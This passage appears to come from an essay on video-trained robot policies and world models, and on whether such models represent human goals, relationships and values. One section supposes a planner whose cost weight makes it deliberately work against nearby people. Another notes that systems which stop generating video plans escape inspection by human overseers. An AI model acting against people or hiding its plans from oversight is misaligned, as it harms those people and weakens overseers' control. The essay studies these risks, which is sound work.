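Most of DreamZero's failures began in its predicted video. Ye and colleagues report that "the policy faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts", including the mistakes. So if the generator learns something from watching people, the robot may start doing it. To test this, the team recorded 12 minutes of first-person video of people performing nine of the missing tasks, and added it to the training data with no record of the movements. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but this is the kind of transfer from observation to behavior that Byrnes describes in language models.

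A video policy would therefore treat the ice-cream queue much as a language model does. If people in its training videos usually join the back, the most likely continuation shows the robot joining the back, and the robot does what the video shows. DreamZero couldn't do this, because its visual memory covers only about six seconds. A generator can also produce a convincing video of something impossible. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that leading video generators understand physics poorly, and that realistic-looking video doesn't indicate better understanding.

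UniPi and DreamZero both follow written instructions and build on generators trained with captions, so they are not text-light agents. They show that developers can use video prediction for imitation, but not how a generator without any language would behave. The formula doesn't require words, because the task *g* could be a picture.

This approach has a safety advantage because people can watch the plan before the robot carries it out. Du and colleagues listed this as an advantage of UniPi, but it may not last. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes a system called Fast-WAM that learns from video prediction during training but doesn't generate video when it acts. Such a robot could still have habits it learned from video, but nobody could check its plan by watching it.

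### Finding actions in unlabeled video

Most internet video has no record of which action caused which change. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes this as a gap between passive prediction and control. One way to bridge it is for a model to invent its own action codes, called latent actions. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, did this with ordinary YouTube footage at Meta. They trained two networks together, using the loss

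$$\mathcal{L}_t = \big\|\,s_{t+1} - p_\psi(s_{0:t}, z_t)\,\big\|_1, \qquad z_t = g_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

The inverse dynamics model *g* compares the current features $s_t$ with the next ones $s_{t+1}$ and produces a short code $z_t$ for what changed. The world model *p* then predicts the next features from the past and that code. If the code could hold unlimited information, *g* could copy the next frame into it. The team prevented this by adding noise to the codes or forcing most of their entries toward zero.

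The codes captured what people in the videos did, such as a man walking into a room, and they transferred between videos. When the researchers applied the code for a man moving left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left. In a scene with two people, only the person standing where the man had been in the first video started to walk. So the codes describe movement at a particular place in the picture, and they don't distinguish a person from a ball. A video model can therefore learn what people do without learning their reasons for doing it.

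Garrido and colleagues then trained a small network to translate robot commands into these codes, so that a planner could use the world model. The planner moved a robot arm to goal positions about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC did. The world model had learned how things move from the people in the YouTube videos, but the planner did not imitate those people.

Others use latent actions to build imitators. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes LAPA, which infers action codes from video and uses them to train a policy. Garrido and colleagues note that researchers in this field often discard the world model afterward. Whether the robot copies people depends on whether its developers keep the policy or the world model.

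### One set of recordings, two uses

Probability theory explains why the same data can serve both purposes. A collection of recordings has some joint distribution of actions and outcomes, which we can split in two ways:

$$p(a \mid o)\;p(o' \mid o, a) \;=\; p(o' \mid o)\;p(a \mid o, o')$$

The first term on the left describes what people in the recordings tend to do, and the second describes what happens when they do it. An imitator uses the first term. A planner uses only the second, and chooses an action by how well its predicted outcome meets the planner's objective. The two terms on the right are the two parts of a video policy. Their product equals the left side, so a video policy also imitates people, but less directly.

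Lu and colleagues treat these as components of one kind of model, and some networks already perform several of the roles. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that Nvidia's model of that name can be adapted to predict the results of movements, infer movements from video, or control a robot. Its makers found that the three tasks share useful structure when the model trains on them together.

Whether an agent imitates people depends on how its developers use its predictions, regardless of the data it learned from. The table gives an example of each combination of data and use. The text planner is hypothetical but would be easy to build.

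| | Predictions become the action | A cost or value selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | A base language model | A planner that predicts how readers will reply to several messages and sends the most profitable one |
| **Video** | UniPi, DreamZero | V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner using latent actions |

The type of data still affects whether imitating people or predicting them is easier. A language model reads and writes in the same tokens, so imitation takes no extra work. With video, someone has to decide to build an imitator and find a way to turn frames into movements.

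Speed currently favors that decision. DreamZero produces new movements about seven times a second, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds for each action. When Assran and colleagues planned with an earlier Cosmos video generator instead, each action took four minutes, so picking up and placing an object would have taken more than an hour.

### Mixing imitation with planning

Developers can also combine the two. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from Nvidia and Stanford University, describes a video model fine-tuned to jointly predict the robot's next movements, the scene that would follow, and how likely the task was to succeed from there. When it only imitated human operators, the model succeeded in 98.5% of trials on one set of simulated tasks and 67.1% on a harder set in simulated kitchens.

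The researchers then added planning. The demonstrations showed almost only successes, so the model often failed to predict mistakes, such as the robot losing its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of the model on 648 recorded attempts by robots, including failures. The original model proposed several movements, the second copy predicted the result of each, and the robot made the one with the highest predicted value. This raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, though the robot needed about five seconds to plan two seconds of movement.

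Imitation limits this kind of search. If the imitator would make a movement with probability *q*, the chance that it appears among *N* independent proposals is at most *Nq*. With eight proposals, the robot has at most an eight-in-a-million chance of choosing a one-in-a-million movement. The limit applies to each decision, so it weakens over a long task, and it doesn't protect against bad behavior that was common among the operators. V-JEPA 2-AC has no comparable limit, because its search starts from random movements.

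A critic of Byrnes's argument said that almost any approach to AI can mix imitation with reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered with another example. Suppose a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say in a given situation. He thinks this would hinder her learning. Being able to *predict* what Bob would say would help her, but that is modeling Bob rather than imitating him. The critic replied that language models get better at many tasks by training on random computer code, which is hardly reflexive repetition, and that people learn from imitation too.

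The robot results support the critic for today's systems, since *Cosmos Policy* began with imitation and planning improved it. Byrnes's claim is about more capable systems. He expects any system that includes imitation to do no better than language models, which he compares to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players. The original AlphaGo weakens this comparison because it also trained on human games before it played against itself. But later versions trained without human games and played better. If the same happens with general-purpose agents, developers will have a strong incentive to remove the imitation that makes them behave like people.

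## What video models represent about people's goals and relationships

A planner that doesn't imitate people could still take their interests into account if its world model represented what people want and how they relate to each other, and its cost function gave those things some weight. Researchers already have three main ways to test whether video models represent people's goals and relationships.

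One way to test what a video model represents is to train a probe. Researchers freeze the model, run clips through it and fit a small classifier to predict some fact from its features, such as whether two people are talking. If a simple linear classifier succeeds on new clips, the features contain that fact in an accessible form. Failure is harder to interpret, because the features might contain the fact in a form that only a more complicated classifier could use.

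Researchers can also ask people which clips resemble each other, then check whether the model's features for those clips are close together. This test is stricter than a probe. A probe might detect from a model's features that one person is comforting another, but if those features mostly encode the background, a hug in a kitchen will be closer to an argument in a kitchen than to a hug in a park.

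Surprise tests come from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. For a video model, surprise is simply prediction error:

$$S = \big\|\,P(x_{\text{past}}) - E(x_{\text{future}})\,\big\|_1$$

Researchers show the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains an impossible event, and count the pair as correct if the model's prediction error is larger for the impossible video. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

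### Intuitive physics

Video models learn some physics without any text. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on three sets of paired videos. In a typical pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in one video but not in the other. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98%, 66% and 62% of pairs on the three sets. Untrained copies of the network scored near chance. A video model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than the untrained copies. Even a V-JEPA model trained on about a week of unique footage beat chance.

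V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects keep existing and keep their shape, but on some tests it did no better than an untrained network at collisions, gravity or whether solid objects block each other. The team also used the length of past video that gave each model its best score, so the figures are best-case results. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found the same kind of ability in SALT, a video model trained differently, which suggests that the ability doesn't depend on one training method. But *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark with more complex scenes, describes a scene in which a hidden ball fails to reappear and V-JEPA's surprise is no higher than when the ball does reappear.

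Surprise scores can also reflect parts of a video that have nothing to do with the impossible event. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) averages the prediction error over all the frames of a video, as many such tests do. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) instead measures the error at the time and place where each impossible event becomes visible. For one V-JEPA model, partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children, the local and whole-video scores disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. Sometimes the model reacted to the event but noise elsewhere hid the reaction, and sometimes it got the right answer because of an error in an irrelevant part of the picture. This example is probably worse than usual, because the model got fewer than half the pairs right on either measure, and agreement rose to about 89% by the end of training.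 But the problem could be more serious for social events, since a glance in an unexpected direction may change only a few pixels.

### Shapes that want things

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) applies the surprise test to goals. It builds on experiments such as one by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, who repeatedly showed babies a hand reaching for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, five- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. They had apparently understood the goal of the earlier reaches to be the ball rather than the left side.

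In the benchmark, simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each test shows a model eight episodes in which a shape behaves consistently, then either an expected or an unexpected ending. Gandhi and colleagues tested a video-prediction network they had trained on thousands of simpler episodes from the same world. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) later tested a model with built-in concepts of goals and preferences. The table gives the share of pairs of endings in which each model rated the unexpected one less plausible.

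| What the model should expect | Video prediction | Built-in goals |
|---|---|---|
| The shape goes to the object it chose before, even if the object has moved | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| One shape's preference doesn't carry over to another shape | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| The shape settles for the other object only if it can't reach its favorite | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| A shape that has moved efficiently continues to do so | 83.1% | 96.0% |
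| The shape fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 79.9% | 98.5% |

The video network's higher scores are less impressive than they look, because it had learned that shapes take short paths to nearby objects, which is often enough to pick the right ending. It also predicted short paths for shapes that had been moving inefficiently all along, and it scored 50.1% on the part of the test that checks for this. When there were two objects, the networks with this kind of memory predicted in about 70% of trials that the shape would go to the closer one, regardless of which it had gone to before.

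The model with built-in goals works backward from behavior. It assumes that each shape has a preference among the objects and some degree of efficiency β, and that in situation *s* it takes action *a* with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\,\beta\,Q(s,a)}$$

where *Q* is higher for actions that lead to the goal in fewer steps. Using Bayes' rule, it finds the preferences and efficiency that best explain the eight earlier trials. A shape that repeatedly passes a nearby object to reach a distant one must prefer the distant one. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote these assumptions in by hand and gave the model the shapes' exact positions instead of pictures. Its success shows that the concept of a preference is enough to solve the task, and leaves open whether a network could learn that concept from video.

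The video network's failure doesn't settle that question either, because the network was small and had seen only moving shapes, while V-JEPA 2 learned from footage of real people. No one appears to have published a result for V-JEPA or a similar self-supervised model on this benchmark. Researchers have compared other video networks with infants on related tasks, and *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites one such comparison, by Hein and Diepold in 2023. Running the benchmark on V-JEPA 2 would take little compute, although a poor score might only mean that the model had rarely seen triangles on a grid.

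### How people compare social scenes

The most detailed test with real people is in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025; revised 2026). It used 250 three-second clips of two people in everyday situations. On each trial, a participant watched three clips and chose the odd one out, and the other two counted as more similar. Participants were told to focus on what the people were doing. Garcia and Isik collected 49,484 of these judgments from 245 participants.

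The researchers compared these judgments with the features of 14 vision models, including V-JEPA 2 and the smaller V-JEPA 2.1. They also ran one-sentence captions of the clips, written by other people, through 22 language models that turn sentences into features. The score, R², is the squared rank correlation between distances in a model's features and the similarities people reported. Because people don't entirely agree with each other, the researchers estimated a ceiling for this score by splitting the judgments in half and measuring how well the halves matched. The ceiling was 0.213.

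| Source of the features | R² on 50 test clips |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, fine-tuned to match caption similarities | 0.123 |
| Best untuned video model (X3D-M) | 0.124 |
| Best language model reading captions | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, fine-tuned on human judgments | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2, fine-tuned on human judgments | 0.172 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.213 |

A model given only the captions matched the participants' judgments more closely than any untuned vision model did, even though the participants never saw the captions. Garcia and Isik suggest that a caption can state the situation directly. "Friends boxing for fun" and "strangers fighting angrily" describe similar movements, and a video model may represent them similarly.

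But the text models' lead is narrow. Only one of the 22 language models beat X3D-M, and V-JEPA 2 did better than more than half of them. Resampling put V-JEPA 2.1's score before tuning between 0.016 and 0.080, so a gap of 0.01 between the best caption model and the best video model means little. The gap between V-JEPA and X3D-M is more interesting for text-light agents. X3D-M learned which differences between videos mattered from categories that people had defined, while V-JEPA's pretraining objective used no such labels.

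To fine-tune the models, the researchers used comparisons among 200 of the clips and kept the other 50 for testing. If people thought clips *i* and *j* belonged together and *k* was the odd one out, training reduced

$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two clips in the model's features. This pulls *i* and *j* together and pushes *k* away until it is farther by a margin of 0.2. A second term compared the distances among 24 clips at a time with the human similarities. Training changed fewer than 2% of the parameters, and V-JEPA 2's score doubled to 0.172, or 81% of the ceiling.

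The researchers also ran the same procedure on V-JEPA 2.1 using the best caption model's judgments in place of the human participants'. This raised its score to 0.123, well below the 0.165 it reached with human judgments. So people's comparisons gave the model information about the scenes that the captions did not.

### Missing or just not prominent

Fine-tuning could have supplied information that the video models lacked, or it could have given more weight to information they already had. Garcia and Isik favor the second explanation, and the small amount of training supports them, since 200 three-second clips are unlikely to teach a network to perceive social life from nothing. Probes of the tuned V-JEPA 2.1 could also predict more accurately how positive, how intense and how dominated by one person an interaction was, although nobody had labeled these qualities for its training.

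The improvement carried over to PHASE, a collection of animations in which two moving shapes help, hinder, chase or ignore each other. A probe on V-JEPA 2.1's original features classified these interactions as friendly, neutral or adversarial with 55% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. After the fine-tuning on human clips, accuracy rose to 81%, close to the roughly 83% agreement among people. The test had only 100 animations, but a gain of 26 points is too large to be noise. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore had some relevant information before fine-tuning, and training on human judgments of interactions such as hugs and arguments made that information easier to use for moving shapes.

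Another study of the same 250 clips is less encouraging. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used linear probes on more than 350 vision networks to predict human ratings of whether the two people in each clip were facing each other, communicating, or acting together physically. They then replaced the network features with 12 numbers that gave only each person's position in three-dimensional space and the direction they faced.

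Adding those 12 numbers to a network's features improved predictions of whether people were facing each other in 99% of the networks, raising the correlation by an average of 0.29. The average gain was 0.15 for communication and 0.08 for physical interaction. So people's positions and the directions they face are not easy to read from most vision networks' features. These averages cover many kinds of network, most of them not JEPAs, and the 12 numbers describe posture rather than motives.

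Even here, the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Qin and Isik got the body poses from a network called 4D Humans. A linear probe on that network's internal features did worse than the average vision network on every rating, even though the poses 4D Humans produced beat most vision networks. A planner's cost function could have the same problem. If it compares features by simple distance, as V-JEPA 2-AC's does, it will be insensitive to social facts that are in the features but barely affect the distances.

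### Gaze and what people do next

By the end of their first year, babies follow an adult's gaze, which helps them learn what the adult is interested in. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze World Model*, tested how much V-JEPA 2.1 picks up about people's gaze. They froze the model, added a small classifier and gave it the location of one person's head in a two-second clip. The classifier had to detect whether that person's gaze moved from one person to another, or between a person and something else.

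With its features frozen, the video model reached an average precision of 69.8 at detecting gaze shifts, where 100 would mean that it ranked every clip with a shift above every clip without one. Features from the best specialized gaze model, which looks at one frame at a time, scored 78.4. Training additional layers on examples labeled with where people were looking raised the video model's score to 88.7. Watching video evidently isn't enough to make gaze prominent in a model's features, even though gaze is a good predictor of what a person will do next.

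Training the new layers to predict the scene as well raised the score by about 2 points on a version of the test that distinguishes types of shift. The complete system could also forecast gaze up to a second ahead. Its average error was 15.6% lower on one dataset and 11% lower on another than that of a baseline that assumed people would keep looking at the same place. This fits the idea that prediction and social understanding support each other, but the system needed thousands of human-labeled examples to achieve these results.

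Predicting people's actions is the task closest to V-JEPA's training. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) gave V-JEPA 2.1 the first half of clips from a large collection of recorded actions. A probe on its features identified the action 78.9% of the time. In a separate test on actions that involve two people, the score was 79.6%. So the model represents people's actions quite well, often before they are complete.

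Much of this is probably recognition of an action already under way. Adding the model's own prediction of a clip's second half to the probe's input lowered accuracy by 3 points. The researchers then trained their own version of V-JEPA 2.1 to predict the second half from the first. This removed the drop in accuracy, but the predictions still added almost nothing to what the first half already showed.

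Video prediction may teach so little about relationships because a model can predict one person's features almost as well without seeing the other person. In the same study, Wei and colleagues tried nine ways of training V-JEPA 2.1 to treat people as separate units. They then hid one person in a two-person clip and had each model predict that person's features, first with the partner visible and then with the partner removed. If a model represented one person as responding to the other, removing the partner should have made its predictions much worse. On natural clips, removing the partner never raised the error by more than 0.72%.

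One of the nine learned to pick the correct hidden person from about 768 candidates 78% of the time (chance is 0.13%), but it relied even less on the partner than the others did. A person's posture and position a moment earlier are usually enough to predict the next few seconds, so training does little to make a model learn about the relationship. The error rose more, by 2.02%, when the best model for this purpose was given scripted interactions in which one person's movements clearly depended on the other's. Longer videos might also help, since someone's reasons for crossing a room are more useful for predicting the next ten minutes than the next second.

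### Video generators and social situations

Commercial video generators handle many social situations much better than these results suggest. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang et al., 2025) turned classic psychology experiments into 15 short tasks, with 135 prompts in total, and tested eight generators on them. The prompts describe a situation but not how it should end. In one, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy stands nearby, and the generator has to show the boy helping her.

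Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts both text and video, then answered five yes-or-no questions about each video: whether the intended behavior appeared, whether the video followed the prompt, whether people acted sensibly, whether cues such as gaze were clear, and whether the picture was stable. The score is the share of yes answers. The table compares the two best generators, from OpenAI and Google, with the weakest, a model that anyone can download.

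| Task | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | LTX-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior in a queue | 82.5% | 75.6% | 20.0% |
| Helping someone complete an action | 62.2% | 48.9% | 24.4% |
| Helping at a cost to oneself | 95.0% | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| Helping based on what the other person can see | 84.4% | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Showing concern for someone in distress | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| Keeping a suitable personal distance | 65.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
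| All 15 tasks | 79.6% | 72.4% | 27.6% |

A generator would score 20% if its picture were stable and everything else were wrong, so LTX-1.0 mostly failed at queueing. The best generators usually got queueing right. They found simple helping harder than showing concern, possibly because helping requires a hand to find and pass the right object within a few seconds. Ten people rated 160 of the videos to check the automatic judge. They ranked the generators similarly but were stricter about whether the social behavior made sense, so the percentages may be somewhat too high.

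The test can't show what a model learns from video alone. All eight generators take written prompts, so they learned from captioned videos. A caption such as "a boy helps a woman pick up her pen" states a goal that someone watching the silent video would have to infer. The judge also learned from text, and language-model agents wrote the prompts. To find out what video contributes by itself, researchers would have to train a generator without captions, start it from an opening frame instead of a prompt, and have people judge the result.

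*MindWorldBench* (2026) gives a video model an opening picture, along with what a person believes and wants, and tests whether the generated video shows the person acting accordingly. This comes closer to how people explain behavior, as the product of a belief and a desire. But because the beliefs and desires are given, a model could pass without being able to infer a belief from behavior.

### Representing a goal and caring about it

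Even if better training closes these gaps, and a video model infers what people want as reliably as Zhi-Xuan's program infers the goals of shapes, an agent could use that knowledge either to help people or to hinder them. In the PHASE animations, a shape needs to know where another shape is going both to clear its path and to block it deliberately.

In a planner, the difference would come down to one number in the cost function. Let $C_{\text{own}}$ be the cost of failing at the agent's own task and *G* the predicted chance that a person nearby gets what they want. The planner could then minimize

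$$C = C_{\text{own}} - \lambda\,G$$

An agent with a positive λ gives up some of its own success to help the person, and one with a negative λ works against them. With λ at zero, the agent behaves like the planner in the ice-cream queue. More video can improve the estimate of *G*, which makes a helpful agent more helpful and a hostile one more dangerous, but it doesn't determine λ. V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function has no λ term.

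## Whether human concepts form without language

A cost function can give weight to people's interests only if the agent has concepts that represent those interests. For example, a planner meant to respect consent needs something in its world model that tracks consent. One optimistic view is that agents can learn human concepts without human writing. If these concepts are good ways to summarize the world, then any system that predicts the human world well enough should arrive at them, whatever data it learned from.

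### Two hypotheses about convergence

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing have no noticeable effect on anything far away. To predict what a gearbox will do, you need the angle of each gear and can ignore the positions of its atoms. If *X* is the detailed state of one part of the world and *Y* is the state of a distant part, there is often a short summary *f(X)* such that

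$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

The hypothesis adds that these summaries are mostly the concepts people already use, and that many different kinds of learner will find them.

Wentworth (2020) applied the idea to human values in *Alignment By Default*, an essay with the same title as the Cosmos Institute's. Trees are messy products of evolution, yet neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal feature for "tree", because the concept captures what matters about trees at a distance. Human values are also a messy product of evolution, but they explain a lot of what people do. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent these values in a similarly simple way.

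The analogy is weaker for some values than for others. The concept of a tree depends almost entirely on trees, but the concept of justice probably depends partly on the social instincts and history of the people who use it. A learner without those instincts and that history might categorize human behavior differently and still predict it well.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. The proof assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions about the same observations. People and a video-trained agent don't meet this assumption, since people also hear what others tell them. A related difficulty, raised in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, is that people often care about things that data from ordinary sensors doesn't determine.

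Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, including different types of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave three reasons: a model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favor simple solutions. In one example, they worked out which colors are similar from how often colors appear near each other in photographs. The resulting arrangement roughly matched both the one language models learn from text and the way people perceive colors.

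Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument holds only if each type of data preserves all the information about the underlying events. When a reviewer asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", they accepted the point and suggested that two models can converge only as far as their data share information. This limit matters a lot for values, because a right to free speech appears almost entirely in text, unlike a fall, which also appears in video.

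### How researchers measure agreement

A video model and a language model produce lists of numbers with different lengths and meanings, so researchers can't compare them directly. Instead they compare neighbors. They take *N* videos with captions, give the videos to one model and the captions to the other, and find the *k* items closest to each item in each model. The score is the average overlap:

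$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{video}}(i)\,\cap\,\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

A clip scores 0.2 if two of the ten clips that the video model places nearest to it are also among the ten whose captions the language model places nearest to its own caption. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10. The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between images and text was 0.16, so the models agreed on fewer than two neighbors in ten on average. They left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

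### What video and text models agree on

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the first broad test on video, had encouraging results. It compared 121 vision and language models, mostly on 1,024 YouTube clips of about ten seconds, each with ten captions by different people. With one caption per clip, the best image model scored about 0.21 from a single frame and 0.22 with its features averaged over several frames. VideoMAEv2, a video model that learns by filling in hidden parts of clips, beat both scores. Using more frames and all ten captions brought scores close to 0.4 without retraining.

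Thin descriptions caused part of the low agreement in earlier work, but there also seems to be a ceiling. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of VideoMAEv2 and one language model, and it levels off at 0.41 however many frames and captions they add. Video generators, the type of model behind robots such as DreamZero, agreed with text only weakly.

The models also handled the order of events differently. In one test with simple animations, the language models treated "a red circle appears after a blue circle" as closest to the same sentence with the colors swapped, which describes the opposite order. In another test, with real videos, replacing the captions with versions that put the events in the wrong order reduced agreement only slightly. Order matters for many moral concepts. For example, asking to borrow a bicycle before taking it is different from asking afterward.

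Getting video models to agree with one another is easier. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JEPAs separately on different views of the same scenes and found that a linear map could approximately translate one model's features into the other's. Two robots might therefore develop concepts that they share with each other but not with us.

### Weaker convergence in 2026 studies

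Three studies from 2026 give a less optimistic picture. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise just because models get bigger. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recorded the scores that unrelated pairs could reach. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

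$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped rising as models improved, but neighbor overlap kept rising. The same was true for video, but only with the larger encoders. The main video test used encoders that had also been trained on human action labels, though the team reports the same trend for versions without that training.

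*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between which items are related and how far apart they are. The researchers linked all the items in each model into the shortest possible tree and found that different models shared many of the same links, so agreement extends beyond close neighbors. But when they also required the distances to match fairly closely, less than 6% of the original agreement between image and text models remained. They found the same weakening in 143 pairs of video and text models.

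This is a problem for planners like V-JEPA 2-AC, which choose actions by distance. Two models can both place a hug closer to a handshake than to a punch but differ in how much closer, and a cost function depends on that amount.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. When there are only 1,024 items to choose from, the nearest neighbor may not be very similar, so two models can agree because neither has a better option. The researchers kept the same test images but increased the number of possible neighbors to 15 million, and agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at the larger sizes, so the larger collection didn't simply make the test impossible. For a photograph of a car, the vision model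 found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car.

Agreement stayed stable when the neighborhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. A smaller test with VideoMAEv2 and 100,000 videos showed the same pattern. So models trained on different types of data agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions didn't solve this, because they stopped helping at 100 to 250 words.

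Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that better language models would agree more with vision models. Among recent models, agreement stopped rising with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, but the rise partly continued with scores on tests closer to predicting text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the original link between ability and agreement depended on the neighbor measure.

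Many value-laden distinctions are details in this sense. For example, play-fighting and real fighting belong to the same broad category. Garcia and Isik's comparison of video models with human judgments suggests that untuned models don't separate such scenes the way people do.

Even high agreement wouldn't prove that two models had the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature becomes active when one person hands another a wallet. It might represent a gift, or it might represent "a gift, a repayment or a quiet robbery". Both fit the clips if nothing in them shows which of the three is happening. To find out which concept a model has, researchers would need to see how it responds to cases that are clearly repayments or robberies.

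### Concepts a camera can't see

A few seconds of video usually show whether someone is running or falling, but a promise is harder to see. For example, two people might talk and shake hands, and a week later one of them delivers a sofa. The delivery looks the same whether the person is keeping a promise, doing a favor or following an order, and if the sofa never arrives, there may be nothing to see.

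Ownership falls somewhere in between. A person unlocking a bicycle might be the owner, a friend who has borrowed it or a thief with the key. But ownership affects what happens later, because the owner usually rides the bicycle and may shout if someone else takes it. A model that watched one street for a year could predict better if it kept track of who normally used what. It would then learn habitual possession, which usually coincides with ownership, but it would still be wrong about a bicycle sold that morning.

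Some signs of consent or refusal are also visible, such as a nod or someone pulling away. But a video of an operation doesn't show whether the patient agreed to it, because that depends on what the doctor said and what the patient understood.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction among the concepts aliens might share with us. Any aliens in our physical world should discover arithmetic and cause and effect. Aliens of about our size in similar surroundings should also have concepts such as containers, tools and agents. The essay predicts more overlap, including apples, money and promises, if they study Earth or train on human data. Internet video is human data, and the people who filmed it chose what was worth recording, so a model trained on it has a better chance of learning human categories than one trained on sensor readings from a steel mill. But human data includes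 both silent footage and written contracts, and promises appear mostly in the contracts.

If the video includes speech, an agent trained on enough of it might learn to understand spoken language, and would then have much of what text provides.

### People who grew up with little language

Some deaf people spend their childhood watching others but have little access to language. They are probably the closest human comparison to an agent trained mainly on video, and the most studied question about them is whether they understand false beliefs. In the standard test, a boy puts a toy under his bed and leaves, and his brother moves it. Someone who understands that the boy now has a false belief expects him to look under the bed. The concepts of consent and deception both depend on this understanding, since a person who agrees because of a lie hasn't really consented.

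Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested false-belief understanding in users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged after new schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s. They compared eight adults who had learned an early, limited form of the language with ten younger people who had learned a richer one. Participants completed picture stories, so the test needed little language. The older group used few signs for mental states and generally failed, despite decades of social experience. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also got better at the test.

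Deaf adults who never learned a shared language are an even closer comparison. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) tested a handful of them in Nicaragua, who communicated through gestures they had developed at home. These adults did as well as the comparison groups at working out what another person could see, and they understood that a photograph can show a scene that has since changed. But they failed the false-belief tests, even though they had been watching people all their lives.

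Deafness itself doesn't delay children's understanding of other people's thoughts. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) studied 176 deaf children and found that those with deaf parents, who usually learn to sign from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age, while those with hearing parents were delayed. Hilary Richardson and colleagues (2020) scanned 12 deaf children who had first encountered sign language up to seven years late. Activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other people's thoughts resembled that of younger children.

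These results suggest that watching people is a poor way to learn about beliefs. However, the two Nicaraguan studies were very small, and people who miss out on language also miss out on schooling and conversation, so it is hard to say which of these matters most. Some experiments also suggest that babies track false beliefs before they can talk, although attempts to repeat them have had mixed results.

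The comparison with AI is even looser. People have social instincts and take part in the life they observe, which should make the task easier for them than for a video model. But V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video, about seven times as long as a 25-year-old has been awake. The test also doesn't measure kindness, and none of these studies found that people with little language cared less about others.

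### Which concepts to expect, and what they would do

Nobody has tested a video-only model on most of these concepts, so the table is an informed guess about a capable model trained on a large amount of silent video of people.

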